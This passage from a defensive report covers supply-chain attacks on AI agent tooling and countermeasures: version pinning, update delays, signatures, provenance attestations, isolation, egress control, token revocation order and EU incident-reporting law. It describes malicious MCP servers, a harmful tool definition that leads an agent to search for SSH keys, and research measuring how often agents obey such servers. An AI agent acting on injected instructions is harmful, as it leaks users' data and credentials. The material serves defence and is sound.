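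Security researchers can find malicious releases without being customers. Three security companies, StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, caught the malicious Agent Framework releases. LiteLLM's malware used the same kind of startup file as those releases, so scanners would probably have found it within a day even if it hadn't caused a crash for any user. Scanning can also happen before release. npm offers providers a staging area where new packages wait for approval, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says that nobody can approve a staged package until a malware scan is complete.

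Suppose, for illustration, that scanners catch 80% of malicious releases during the delay and early users catch half of the rest, for a total of 90%. If everyone waits, the total falls to 80%, but people who would have updated early avoid the attacks that scanners catch. Universal delay therefore weakens the protection without removing it. The loss is greatest for harmful changes that resemble normal behaviour, such as the extra recipient in postmark-mcp, because scanners would catch far fewer of them.

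An organisation can recover some of this loss by first testing updates on a few machines that hold no real credentials. Thoughtworks recommends staged deployment as one alternative to a short waiting period.

### Letting urgent fixes through

Delaying updates also delays security fixes. If an organisation installs 20 fixes a year and delays each by seven days, it adds a total of 140 days of exposure to flaws that attackers may already know about. For example, a customer using the flawed version of mcp-remote would have remained open to commands from a malicious server while it waited for the fix.

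Security updates are usually exempt from the waiting period. Dependabot proposes them immediately, and Thoughtworks recommends a fast route for urgent patches that someone has verified. Verification matters because an attacker can describe any release as urgent. The second malicious Agent Framework release looked like a fix for the first, so an employee in a hurry could easily have exempted it.

It is safer to exempt a version from the waiting period only if an independent advisory names it as the fix. The customer should then install that exact version, because a rule that allows "this version or newer" would also allow a malicious release published an hour later. Fixes that the provider never labels as security updates will still arrive late.

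### Comparing successive versions

The customer can compare an update with the last approved version by downloading both, without running them, and using a program to list the files and lines that have changed. Reviewing the changes takes little work for one small package but a lot when a large package changes every few days, so many organisations would have to rely on software to pick out the unusual ones.

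How an attacker makes a change affects what a reviewer sees. In version 1.26.2 of Agent Framework, the attacker restored Microsoft's original initialisation file and moved the harmful startup code to a separate file. Help Net Security says this made the change harder to spot, which is probably true for a reviewer who checks only the files Microsoft wrote. But a list of all differences would have shown a new startup file in a package that mainly installs other packages.

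The malicious dforge-mcp release was a harder case because its loader, the code that fetches the rest of the malware, was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file. A comparison could still show that line, but a reviewer might not understand it.

Comparing a release with its public source has a similar limit. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats a mismatch as a source of risk, but someone still has to judge whether an unfamiliar change is malicious.

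### Signatures

Providers can sign whole releases, just as they sign tool definitions under ETDI, and customers can check the signatures with the provider's public key. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it.

The customer needs to get the public key from somewhere an attacker cannot alter. LiteLLM signs its Docker images with the same key each time. The release notes in *pypi litellm 1.87.3* recommend fetching the public key by the hash of the commit that introduced it. Users can also fetch it by release tag, which is easier to read but relies on rules that prevent anyone from moving the tag.

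Signing requires the provider to protect its key for years and customers to find the right public key for each provider. PyPI has disabled the older PGP signatures, and Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) presents attestations as a replacement that is easier to use and that PyPI itself can verify.

A signature check can detect an altered copy, like the Claude Code extension, but not a harmful file that the provider's own process signed, like LiteLLM's October release.

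### Short-lived publishing credentials

Attackers often get into a registry with a permanent publishing credential found on a developer's computer or build server. Trusted publishing removes the need to store such a credential. The maintainer tells the registry which code repository and workflow file may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which the registry exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

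Trusted publishing requires the provider to use a build service that the registry supports, but it has few other drawbacks. In March, it would have left no permanent PyPI credential in BerriAI's build system for the malicious Trivy scanner to steal. BerriAI would also have had to run the scanner separately from the publishing job, because malware inside that job could have requested its own credential. BerriAI's *Security Update* initially suggested that the attackers had compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. If they had, these measures would not have been enough, because the attackers could have created a new token themselves.

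npm has also shortened the life of the tokens it still issues. Tokens that can publish packages now last seven days by default and 90 days at most, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). But an attacker needs only minutes to publish malware, and The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) points out that developers can still create 90-day tokens that bypass the second login factor. Staged publishing is stronger because a person must approve each release with a second factor, so a credential stolen from a build server isn't enough. Providers have to turn it on themselves.

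None of this helps if the attacker controls the approved process, as in LiteLLM's October compromise.

### What a provenance attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of where a file came from. PyPI accepts two kinds. A PyPI Publish attestation identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded the file, while a build attestation also links the file to a source commit, a build platform and the build instructions.

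The build attestation follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how difficult the record is to forge:

| SLSA build level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The provider supplies a record of how it built the file, which may be easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps |

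Many projects sign these records through Sigstore, a free public service. The build job proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate for a temporary key, so nobody has to protect a signing key for years. The job signs a statement containing the file's hash, and Sigstore enters the signature in a public log. According to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub workflow produce attestations by default.

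Suppose a customer receives an email package with a build attestation. The customer's software checks the signature, confirms that the hash matches the file, and compares the repository and workflow with those it expects. If these checks pass, the customer knows that the named workflow built this file from the named commit. The attestation does not show who wrote the commit, whether anyone reviewed it, or whether the code is safe.

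An attacker who alters the source can produce a valid attestation for malware. On 9 September, an attacker used the dforge-mcp maintainer's GitHub account to change the source, and rewrote the release workflow so that it could publish unattended. The malicious version was the latest release for almost 36 minutes, and its attestation accurately named the attacker's commit. CloudSEK concluded that provenance shows where software was built, "not whether its source was honest".

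The same weakness appeared in a much larger attack in August. An intruder took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a library with about 127 million weekly downloads, and published malicious versions with valid provenance. SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* reports that the malware spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours. A build attestation for Amazon Q 1.84.0 would likewise have been accurate, because AWS's own process built the altered source.

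An attestation sometimes contains evidence of an attack that nobody checks. On 1 June 2026, attackers published more than 30 malicious Red Hat packages from temporary branches, which are separate lines of development in a repository. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm accepted a workflow with the trusted file name from any branch, and that the provenance attestation correctly recorded the temporary branch. A customer who accepted only releases from the main branch could have rejected the packages. Maintainers could also have blocked them by filling in a setting that many leave blank, which takes about five minutes per package (Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*).

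### When a missing attestation is a warning

If a project has always published attestations, a release without one suggests that somebody bypassed its normal process. PyPI now shows a warning when this happens, or when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than before. Many older or smaller projects have never published attestations, so a missing attestation alone is little reason for suspicion.

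Customers can also keep their own record of who published each file. The pylock.toml lock-file format stores this information, as Python developer Brett Cannon explains in *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* on snarky.ca. If the publisher's details disappear in a proposed new version, the reviewer has a reason to hold the update.

This would probably not have worked for LiteLLM in March. Dholakia and Jaff wrote after the attack that BerriAI planned to adopt trusted publishing and had begun. Cannon describes trusted publishing as a prerequisite for attestations on PyPI, so LiteLLM's earlier releases almost certainly had none, and the malicious versions would not have stood out for lacking them. An undated post from LiteLLM, written after the change to trusted publishing, still lists build provenance as future work.

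The public accounts of the Agent Framework attack do not establish whether version 1.26.0 or earlier releases had attestations. If they did, the attacker's direct uploads would probably have lacked them, and PyPI's new warning would have applied. Help Net Security described that feature on 9 November, eight days before the attack. Customers can check the earlier releases in PyPI's Release History tab, which shows each version's provenance status. Only people who opened the project's page would have seen the warning, and an automatic update does not open that page.

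### The flaw in npm's trusted publishing

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed that attackers could have used trusted publishing to take over more than 1,500 npm packages without stealing a credential. The problem was how npm identified the approved repository.

GitHub's identity tokens include each repository's name and permanent number, but npm checked only the name until the first successful release from that repository. If a maintainer set up trusted publishing but renamed or deleted the repository before using it, the old name could become available. An attacker could then register that name, add a workflow file with the expected name, and receive permission to publish the maintainer's package (The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026)).

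Bloom carried out the whole attack on a package and repositories that it controlled. The resulting release had a valid attestation that named the attacker's repository. Many of the exposed packages had probably been published without attestations previously, so customers might have mistaken the malicious release for an improvement. A customer could have detected it by comparing the named repository with the project's real one.

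Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six later messages. On 2 October, GitHub announced an unused trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity.

This leaves attackers much less time to claim an abandoned name. GitHub did not say in its statement whether it also tied older configurations to permanent identities. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw before the change. Bloom says that npm's connection with GitLab, another code-hosting service, has the same weakness.

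In April, GitHub (2026) announced that it would add permanent numbers to the identity tokens that workflows use to log in to cloud services, because a new owner of an old name could otherwise inherit the previous owner's access. npm could have applied the same principle before Bloom's report.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and their versions. A build tool can generate it automatically in a standard format such as CycloneDX. Most of the work is keeping the lists up to date and searchable across the organisation.

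The list does not verify that a component is safe. The malicious LiteLLM code was inside LiteLLM's own files, so the only change in the list would have been the version number. Once a warning appears, though, an organisation that had received LiteLLM through an agent framework could use the list to find it in seconds instead of hours, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

Automatically comparing an update with advisory databases depends on somebody having published a warning that the organisation's software can read. When CloudSEK reported on dforge-mcp, 11 days after the attack, neither OSV nor GitHub's advisory database had an entry for it, so this check would have found nothing.

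### What each check would have done

None of these checks would have protected Drift's customers, because the theft involved no new version of the chatbot. An accurate attestation for Drift's software would have stayed accurate throughout the theft. Customers of hosted MCP servers have a similar gap in protection because they receive no file to pin or compare. Shen and colleagues note that the protocol does not require servers to provide cryptographic proof of their identity or the integrity of their content.

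The table assumes the customer already had a clean version and applied the check to every update. "Stops" means the customer would have avoided the harmful version. "May detect" means the check could have exposed or blocked it, depending on the condition given in the table.

| Check | postmark-mcp | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Agent Framework | Amazon Q Developer | Claude Code on Cursor's marketplace | Salesloft Drift |
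|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by version | Stops: customer stays on 1.0.15 or earlier | Stops: if the pin covers indirect dependencies | Stops: customer stays on 1.26.0 | Stops: customer stays on a version before 1.84.0 | May detect: avoids the altered versions only if the pin names another one | No effect: the attack needed no new version |
| Pinning by hash | Stops: the harmful file has a new hash | Stops: if hashes cover indirect dependencies | Stops: both harmful files have new hashes | Stops: the harmful file has a new hash | Stops: the altered copy has a different hash | No effect: the attack changed no file |
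| Internal mirror of approved versions | Stops: unless a reviewer approves 1.0.16 | Stops: unless a reviewer approves the new version | Stops: unless a reviewer approves the apparent fix | Stops: unless a reviewer approves 1.84.0 | Stops: if the mirror includes extensions | No effect: requests went straight to Salesforce |
| 24-hour delay | No effect: the warning took about 8 days | Stops: PyPI acted within 3 hours | Stops: PyPI acted within an hour | No effect: the notice took about 6 days | Stops: if the clock starts with the altered copy | No effect: there was no release to delay |
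| 7-day delay | May detect: about one day of exposure remains | Stops: PyPI acted within 3 hours | Stops: PyPI acted within an hour | May detect: the first notice came a day before the delay ended | Stops: if the clock starts with the altered copy | No effect: there was no release to delay |
| Comparing successive versions | May detect: a new outside address appears | May detect: new code and a startup file appear | May detect: a new startup file appears | May detect: if the reviewer notices the added instruction | May detect: new code appears in one file | No effect: there were no two versions to compare |
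| Signature | No effect: the developer could sign his own change | May detect: if BerriAI signed releases with a key the attackers lacked | May detect: if Microsoft signed releases with a key the attacker lacked | No effect: AWS released the altered code itself | May detect: if the editor checks for Anthropic's signature | No effect: a genuine file stays genuine |
| Provenance attestation | No effect: he could attest his own change | No effect: earlier releases almost certainly had none | May detect: if earlier releases had them | No effect: the record would accurately name AWS's altered source | May detect: if Anthropic attests its releases | No effect: the attack involved no build |
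| Bill of materials | No effect: only the version number changes | No effect: helps find copies only after a warning | No effect: the genuine core package stays listed | No effect: the instruction is not a separate component | No effect: the added code is not a separate component | No effect: it does not list who holds access tokens |
| Trusted publishing by the provider | No effect: the developer controls publication | Stops: if attackers had only the stolen token and the scanner ran separately | May detect: a direct upload could lack the usual attestation | No effect: the official process published the altered source | No effect: attackers wrote directly to the cache | No effect: the stolen tokens opened customer accounts, not a registry |

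## Limiting and ending a compromised provider's access

An organisation that checks every update will still sometimes accept a harmful one, and these checks don't protect against the use of a token stolen from a provider's server. In either case, the damage depends on what the provider could access and how quickly the organisation can end that access.

### Narrow tokens and separate credentials

A token should allow only the requests its tool needs. The hypothetical company's agent looks up customers by email address, so its connector needs to read only one record at a time. A token limited to this is much less useful to a thief than one that can export the whole table. If a service offers only broad scopes, such as reading all records, as many do, the company may have to put a small program of its own in front of the database to answer single lookups and refuse everything else.

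Each tool also needs its own credential. If the mail package and the connector share one, a thief who compromises either gets the permissions of both, and the company can't cancel the thief's access without stopping both tools. The credential should belong to a service account, which exists for one program, rather than to an employee. BerriAI's agent system had no service account for GitHub and used the organisation owner's token, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026).

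Short expiry limits how long a stolen access token works. If a token lasts an hour, a copy stolen at a random moment is usable for 30 minutes on average. Short expiry helps little if the thief also has the refresh token, as in the Drift case. Some services therefore issue refresh tokens that work only once. If the thief and the provider both try to use the same one, the service can detect the reuse and cancel the connection. Larsen and colleagues also advised Salesforce customers to set session timeouts, which limit how long a stolen session works.

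Keys for AI models should have a spending limit. Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* describes a grey market where thieves use stolen keys to resell access to AI models. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found companies that had lost millions of dollars this way before they noticed.

### Isolation and egress control

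Isolation confines a tool to the files and services it needs. *AgentBound* (2025) proposes permissions for MCP servers, similar to those for mobile phone apps. Each server comes with a list of the access it needs, such as reading files or using the network, and a separate program blocks everything else. The server's developer may write this list, so a compromised provider could add permissions to it in an update. The customer should keep the approved list and treat any addition as a new request.

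Egress control restricts the outside addresses a program may send data to. After the Agent Framework attack, Eric Paulsen of Coder told Help Net Security that organisations should block outbound connections to anything that isn't on an approved list. This would have stopped that malware from sending out the data it collected, since webhook.site was its only destination. Paulsen also recommended deleting build environments after each job, which leaves less data for malware to collect and prevents it from remaining there between jobs.

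Network rules are less effective when an agent has several tools. Errico and colleagues point out that an agent connected to several MCP servers can carry data between them. Even if the database connector has no outside network access, the agent can read a record through it and pass the record to a mail tool that does have access.

### Rules on data and human approval

An organisation can close this gap with rules on which data may pass from one tool to another. For the hypothetical company, they might look like this:

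| Data | Where the agent may send it | What the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's record | A reply to that customer | Emails to anyone else, and calls to other providers' tools |
| The text of a support email | The customer lookup, but only the sender's address | A sentence in the email that reaches a tool for running commands |
| Source code | The company's code-hosting service | Code in an email or a database query |

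Software outside the model has to enforce these rules, because a model that has read a malicious instruction may ignore them. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes three systems that do this. Progent checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. IPIGuard has the agent plan its tool calls and the dependencies between them before it starts work, then restricts it to that plan. CaMeL prevents untrusted data from determining which steps the agent takes. A fixed plan would probably have blocked the Deadbugz attack, since a text-formatting task gives the agent no reason to search for SSH keys. It would give less protection if the harmful tool definition was already present when the agent made the plan.

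Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. If the agent sends 600 emails a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the job takes five hours. If only 12 of those emails go to a new recipient or carry an attachment, checking just those takes six minutes, and the person is more likely to read them.

The approver also has to see the final action. In the postmark-mcp case, a window that displayed only the model's request would not have shown the blind copy.

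### Tests of these limits on agents

Most of the tests so far use attacks that the researchers designed themselves. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested agents without extra defences against twelve malicious servers built to resemble plausible real tools, using several combinations of host application and model. An attack counted as a success if the server achieved its aim and neither the host nor the model stopped it. Success rates were high overall, and some attacks worked every time. Some results differed between hosts that used the same model, so choosing a cautious model is not enough. Reasoning models did not always resist the attacks better than other models.

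*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compared two ways of keeping an agent away from tools it shouldn't use. On 200 adversarial tasks with three models, a written instruction failed in 4 to 37% of cases, depending on the model. A proxy that hid the forbidden tools and refused any calls to them reduced the failure rate to 0% and added less than two milliseconds to each request. The 0% rate is expected, because the proxy rejects those calls whatever the model does, and it doesn't cover misuse of a permitted tool, as happened with postmark-mcp.

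*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) tested the policies of the Omega platform in five attack scenarios, using agents with access to three servers of simulated tools. The policies block privileged tools or require the user's input before an agent can use them. In the scenario where the attacker tried to gain higher privileges, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0%. The agents also did their normal work better with the policies than under attack without them, because the policies' error messages helped the models adapt.

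The test closest to a provider that changes after onboarding is in *ACLE-MCP* (2026). The system gives the agent a short lease for each protected call. Before the call goes through, a gate checks that the lease covers it and that the provider's server has recently proved which software it is running. The researchers tried six families of misuse that take place after approval:

| Protection | Families blocked, out of six |
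|---|---|
| Ordinary access token (OAuth) | 0 |
| Proof of the server's software at connection only | 0 |
| Narrow permission for each call | 4 |
| Least-privilege rules that take earlier calls into account | 5 |
| Full system | 6 |

All five let every harmless task through. With the full system, 95% of requests finished within 15.34 milliseconds, up from 12.20, measured on 40 requests for each of the two set-ups. These figures come from a simulation on the researchers' own machines, so the delay could be longer with real remote servers. The check on the server's software would accept a harmful version that the customer had already approved as genuine, such as one released by an insider.

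### What postmark-mcp could take under different limits

Suppose the hypothetical company's support mailbox holds 50,000 old messages and receives 600 more each day, and the agent answers each new one. If the mail package turns harmful and stays in use for eight days, it could read 4,800 incoming messages and 4,800 replies.

| Access | Messages the package could take | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Full mailbox, no egress control | 59,600 | A direct connection to the attacker, or email |
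| Full mailbox, connections to the mail service only | 59,600 | Email |
| Send-only, no egress control | 4,800 | A direct connection, or a blind copy |
| Send-only, connections to the mail service only | 4,800 | A blind copy |
| Send-only, through a company relay that checks recipients | Far fewer | A reply to an address the attacker controls |

Send-only access reduces the exposure by far the most, because it keeps stored and incoming mail out of the provider's reach. Some incoming text would still leak, since replies often quote the message they answer. The real package could take only outgoing mail, so send-only access would not have reduced what it stole.

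Ordinary egress control would not have helped against the real package either, because the company must allow connections to Postmark in order to send mail.

The relay is a small mail server that the company runs. It holds the Postmark credential, and the package can send mail only through it. The relay rejects any message with a recipient, including a blind copy, whose address differs from the one on the support ticket. This check would have stopped the copies to giftshop.club, but it would also reject some legitimate mail, for example when a customer asks the company to copy in a colleague. An attacker who knew about the relay could get around this check by opening a support ticket and having the package add other customers' text to the reply.

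Isolation and egress control don't stop a provider from copying data it needs to see. Postmark itself has to read a message's recipients and content to deliver it, and a hosted connector has to receive the customer's request before it can answer. If an attacker takes over either provider's servers, the copying happens outside the customer's network, where those controls don't apply. The customer's only options are to send less data, for instance by emailing a link to a document that requires a login instead of attaching it, or to run the software on its own machines.

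### Tensorlake: isolating the agent but not the installer

Tensorlake is a cloud platform that runs AI agents, and the code they write, in isolated environments. Developers use it through a software development kit, an npm package they install on their own computers and build servers. In October 2026, attackers released a malicious version of that package, 0.5.144.

The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports StepSecurity's finding that someone added the malicious files to Tensorlake's main code branch under a maintainer's name at 01:20 UTC on 7 October. Tensorlake's own release process published them about a day later. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) warned of the compromise soon after, at 02:54 UTC on 8 October.

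*Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that detection came about 11 minutes after publication and that the package usually had about 12,000 downloads a week. At that rate, the version would have been downloaded about 13 times before detection, and some of those downloads were probably automated. npm later removed the version.

The malware ran as soon as npm installed the package. Tensorlake's isolation was intact, but it was designed to keep agents away from other systems. The package ran outside that isolation, on a developer's machine that held cloud passwords, publishing credentials and the configuration files of AI tools such as Claude and Cursor. Installing packages in a disposable environment without real credentials would have left the malware little to steal. Developers can also configure npm not to run installation scripts.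 That would have prevented the malware from starting automatically here, but it does not stop malicious code that runs when a program loads the package.

An approved list of addresses might have failed too. If the malware could not use its main server, it could upload the stolen data in encrypted form to a public repository on GitHub, which few software companies can block.

Revoking a stolen token could also cause further harm. The malware included a monitoring program that repeatedly checked whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub refused the token, the program ran further code supplied by the attacker. Mishcon de Reya says this code would wipe the user's home directory, while The Hacker News says only that a destructive effect is likely.

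Wiz had found a similar program in May that checked the token every 60 seconds, could try to wipe the home directory, and stopped after 24 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026). *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes another, from the keyv attack in August, whose behavior nobody could predict because the attacker could change its instructions remotely. It seems safest to assume the same for Tensorlake.

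### Monitoring that does not depend on reputation

Some signs of misuse mean the same thing whether the provider has a good record or none. One is an attempt to use a decoy credential, a key that looks real but opens nothing and that no legitimate program uses. The attempt shows that someone has read the key where the organisation stored it, so false alarms are rare.

Decoys would have suited the Drift case. A company could have put a decoy AWS key in a fake support case, and an attempt to use the key would have left a record at AWS. Decoys work less well against a thief who reads stolen mail without trying the credentials in it. A decoy GitHub token should be a genuine token with no useful permissions, since malware like Tensorlake's might treat an invalid token as a revoked one.

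A connection to a new destination is another useful sign. The organisation should compare the destination with the addresses the tool needs for its job, rather than with a recorded baseline, which may already include the attacker's address. For the same reason, a limit on exports should reflect the tool's purpose. A website chatbot might add a few hundred records a day and has no need to read thousands. With a limit of 500 records a day, an attacker could steal at most 5,000 in ten days.

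The organisation can also check where a provider's requests come from. Of the 20 addresses that Larsen and colleagues listed for the Drift intruder, 18 were exits from Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic. A sales chatbot has no obvious reason to use Tor. But this check fails if the intruder works from the provider's own servers. It can also cause an outage if the provider adds an address without telling its customers.

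Where these signs are reliable, the system should suspend access automatically and let a person review the decision afterwards. The final export from Cloudflare's account took less than three and a half minutes, too little time for someone to read an alert and act on it.

### Ending access in the right order

When staff learn that a provider's code has run on their machines, many will want to cancel every credential immediately. Marinho considers this the right reflex in almost every such attack but the wrong first step in the keyv case, because of the token monitor. Staff can rarely rule out such a program in the first hour, so this order is safer:

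1. Isolate the affected machines from the network, but leave them switched on. This stops further theft, and a machine's memory may contain evidence that a shutdown would erase. It also keeps a token monitor from receiving GitHub's refusal. The connection should be cut completely, since a web filter that answers with its own error page might look like a refusal. After the Agent Framework attack, StepSecurity advised users to isolate machines before running Python again, which could restart the malware.

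2. Preserve the evidence. Staff should copy the logs and the malware's files, without running them, to a place the attacker can't reach. The monitor in the keyv attack deleted itself after about 24 hours, and its recorded start time helps establish how long the machine was exposed. In LiteLLM's October compromise, Help Net Security reports, the intruder used a third engineer's account to delete records of the release process, which left investigators with fewer logs.

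3. Block the provider everywhere. Staff should remove the package from internal mirrors, stop automatic updates and disable the provider's tools in every agent, or another machine may install the same release during the clean-up. One block may not be enough. LiteLLM's malicious Docker images remained available until 14:20 UTC, almost an hour after the package had left PyPI.

4. Remove any token monitor, then revoke tokens and end open sessions. Issuing a new key is not enough if the old one still works. Marinho starts with the npm token, because the worm uses it to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages.

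5. Rebuild the affected machines from a clean copy. Deleting the known malicious files may leave others behind. Tensorlake's malware also changed settings in the code repositories it could reach, so that it would run again when somebody opened the project in Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. Staff should therefore check repositories before copying them to the new machine.

6. Create new credentials from a clean machine. Any malware still on an old one could steal the replacements as well. The new credentials should cover everything the compromised machine could reach, not just the accounts that show signs of misuse.

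7. Trace what the agent did. Its logs may show which tools it called, what data it passed to them, and what it sent or changed. A harmful instruction could have led it to alter code or send a document through a different, honest provider. The logs need protection too, because BerriAI found that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in text that a gateway might record.

The main drawback of this order is that the thief can keep using copied tokens from elsewhere until the fourth step. Once every affected machine is offline, staff could reasonably revoke the most dangerous tokens from a clean machine before removing the monitor, provided that nobody reconnects the affected machines until the monitor is gone. The risk is that staff have missed an affected machine and it is still online.

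A hosted connector like Drift runs no provider code on the customer's machines, so there is none to isolate or trigger. The customer should revoke the tokens immediately and export the logs right after.

Staff should also confirm that each old credential has stopped working. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, overlooked one token while responding to the TanStack attack in May. The attacker used it to keep access to the company's private code repositories and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. BerriAI made the same kind of mistake when it didn't cancel its master key.

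### Conditions for readmission

A provider that has removed the malware may still have the weakness that let the attacker in. Before reconnecting it, the customer should ask how the attacker got in, what the provider has changed to close that route, and whether it has cancelled all the exposed credentials. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift before the company could have said how the attacker got in.

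An outside investigation is more convincing if the investigators can examine the evidence themselves. Grafana had finished its internal investigation by 1 June (Grafana Labs, 2026). Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that Mandiant then searched the company's logs directly and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code delivered to users. Although Grafana paid for the audit and published the result, the audit is still stronger evidence than a provider's own assurance.

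If the provider was a victim, the customer should readmit it with new credentials and only the permissions the provider can justify, and watch it more closely for a few months. But if the provider itself caused the harm, as the developer of postmark-mcp apparently did, a technical repair doesn't address the problem, and the customer should look for a replacement.

### Contracts and legal duties

Many contracts require a provider to report a breach of customer data only after confirming it, so the provider can comply and still say nothing for weeks while it investigates. A better clause requires notice within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, once the provider suspects that someone has gained unauthorized access to its customers' tokens or its release process. The clause should also make the provider name the affected tokens, share the relevant times and network addresses, and require the same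 notice from its own suppliers. Users of free packages usually have no contract that could include these terms.

Two European Union laws set their own deadlines. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers software and hardware that manufacturers supply commercially on the EU market. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale, and most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial businesses in the EU.

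| | Cyber Resilience Act | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The product's manufacturer | The financial firm |
| What | Severe incidents affecting the product's security, and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting | Major incidents in the firm's information technology |
| First report | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware |
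| Second report | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of the first report |
| Final report | Within a month of the second report for an incident; within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability | Within a month of the second report |
| Recipient | A national computer-security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The firm's financial regulator |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an incident is severe if, among other things, it has put or could put malicious code into a product or its users' systems. A malicious release under a provider's official name would normally qualify, so the duty could apply to the LiteLLM release in October and the Agent Framework releases in November, if their publishers count as manufacturers of those products.

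The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this. The manufacturer's duties normally do not apply to a developer who makes no money from a free package. They also normally do not apply to a standalone hosted service, because the Act covers remote processing only when the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

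Some customers must report compromises under other rules. After the TanStack attack, NHS England (2026) told health organisations to report any evidence of compromise immediately to its security operations centre.

DORA also requires a financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for information technology services. Each contract must oblige the provider to help during an incident, free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm audit rights, require the provider to report developments that could seriously affect the service, and allow enough time to move to a replacement. A free package from a public registry usually has no contract to register, but the firm must still report a major incident that the package causes.
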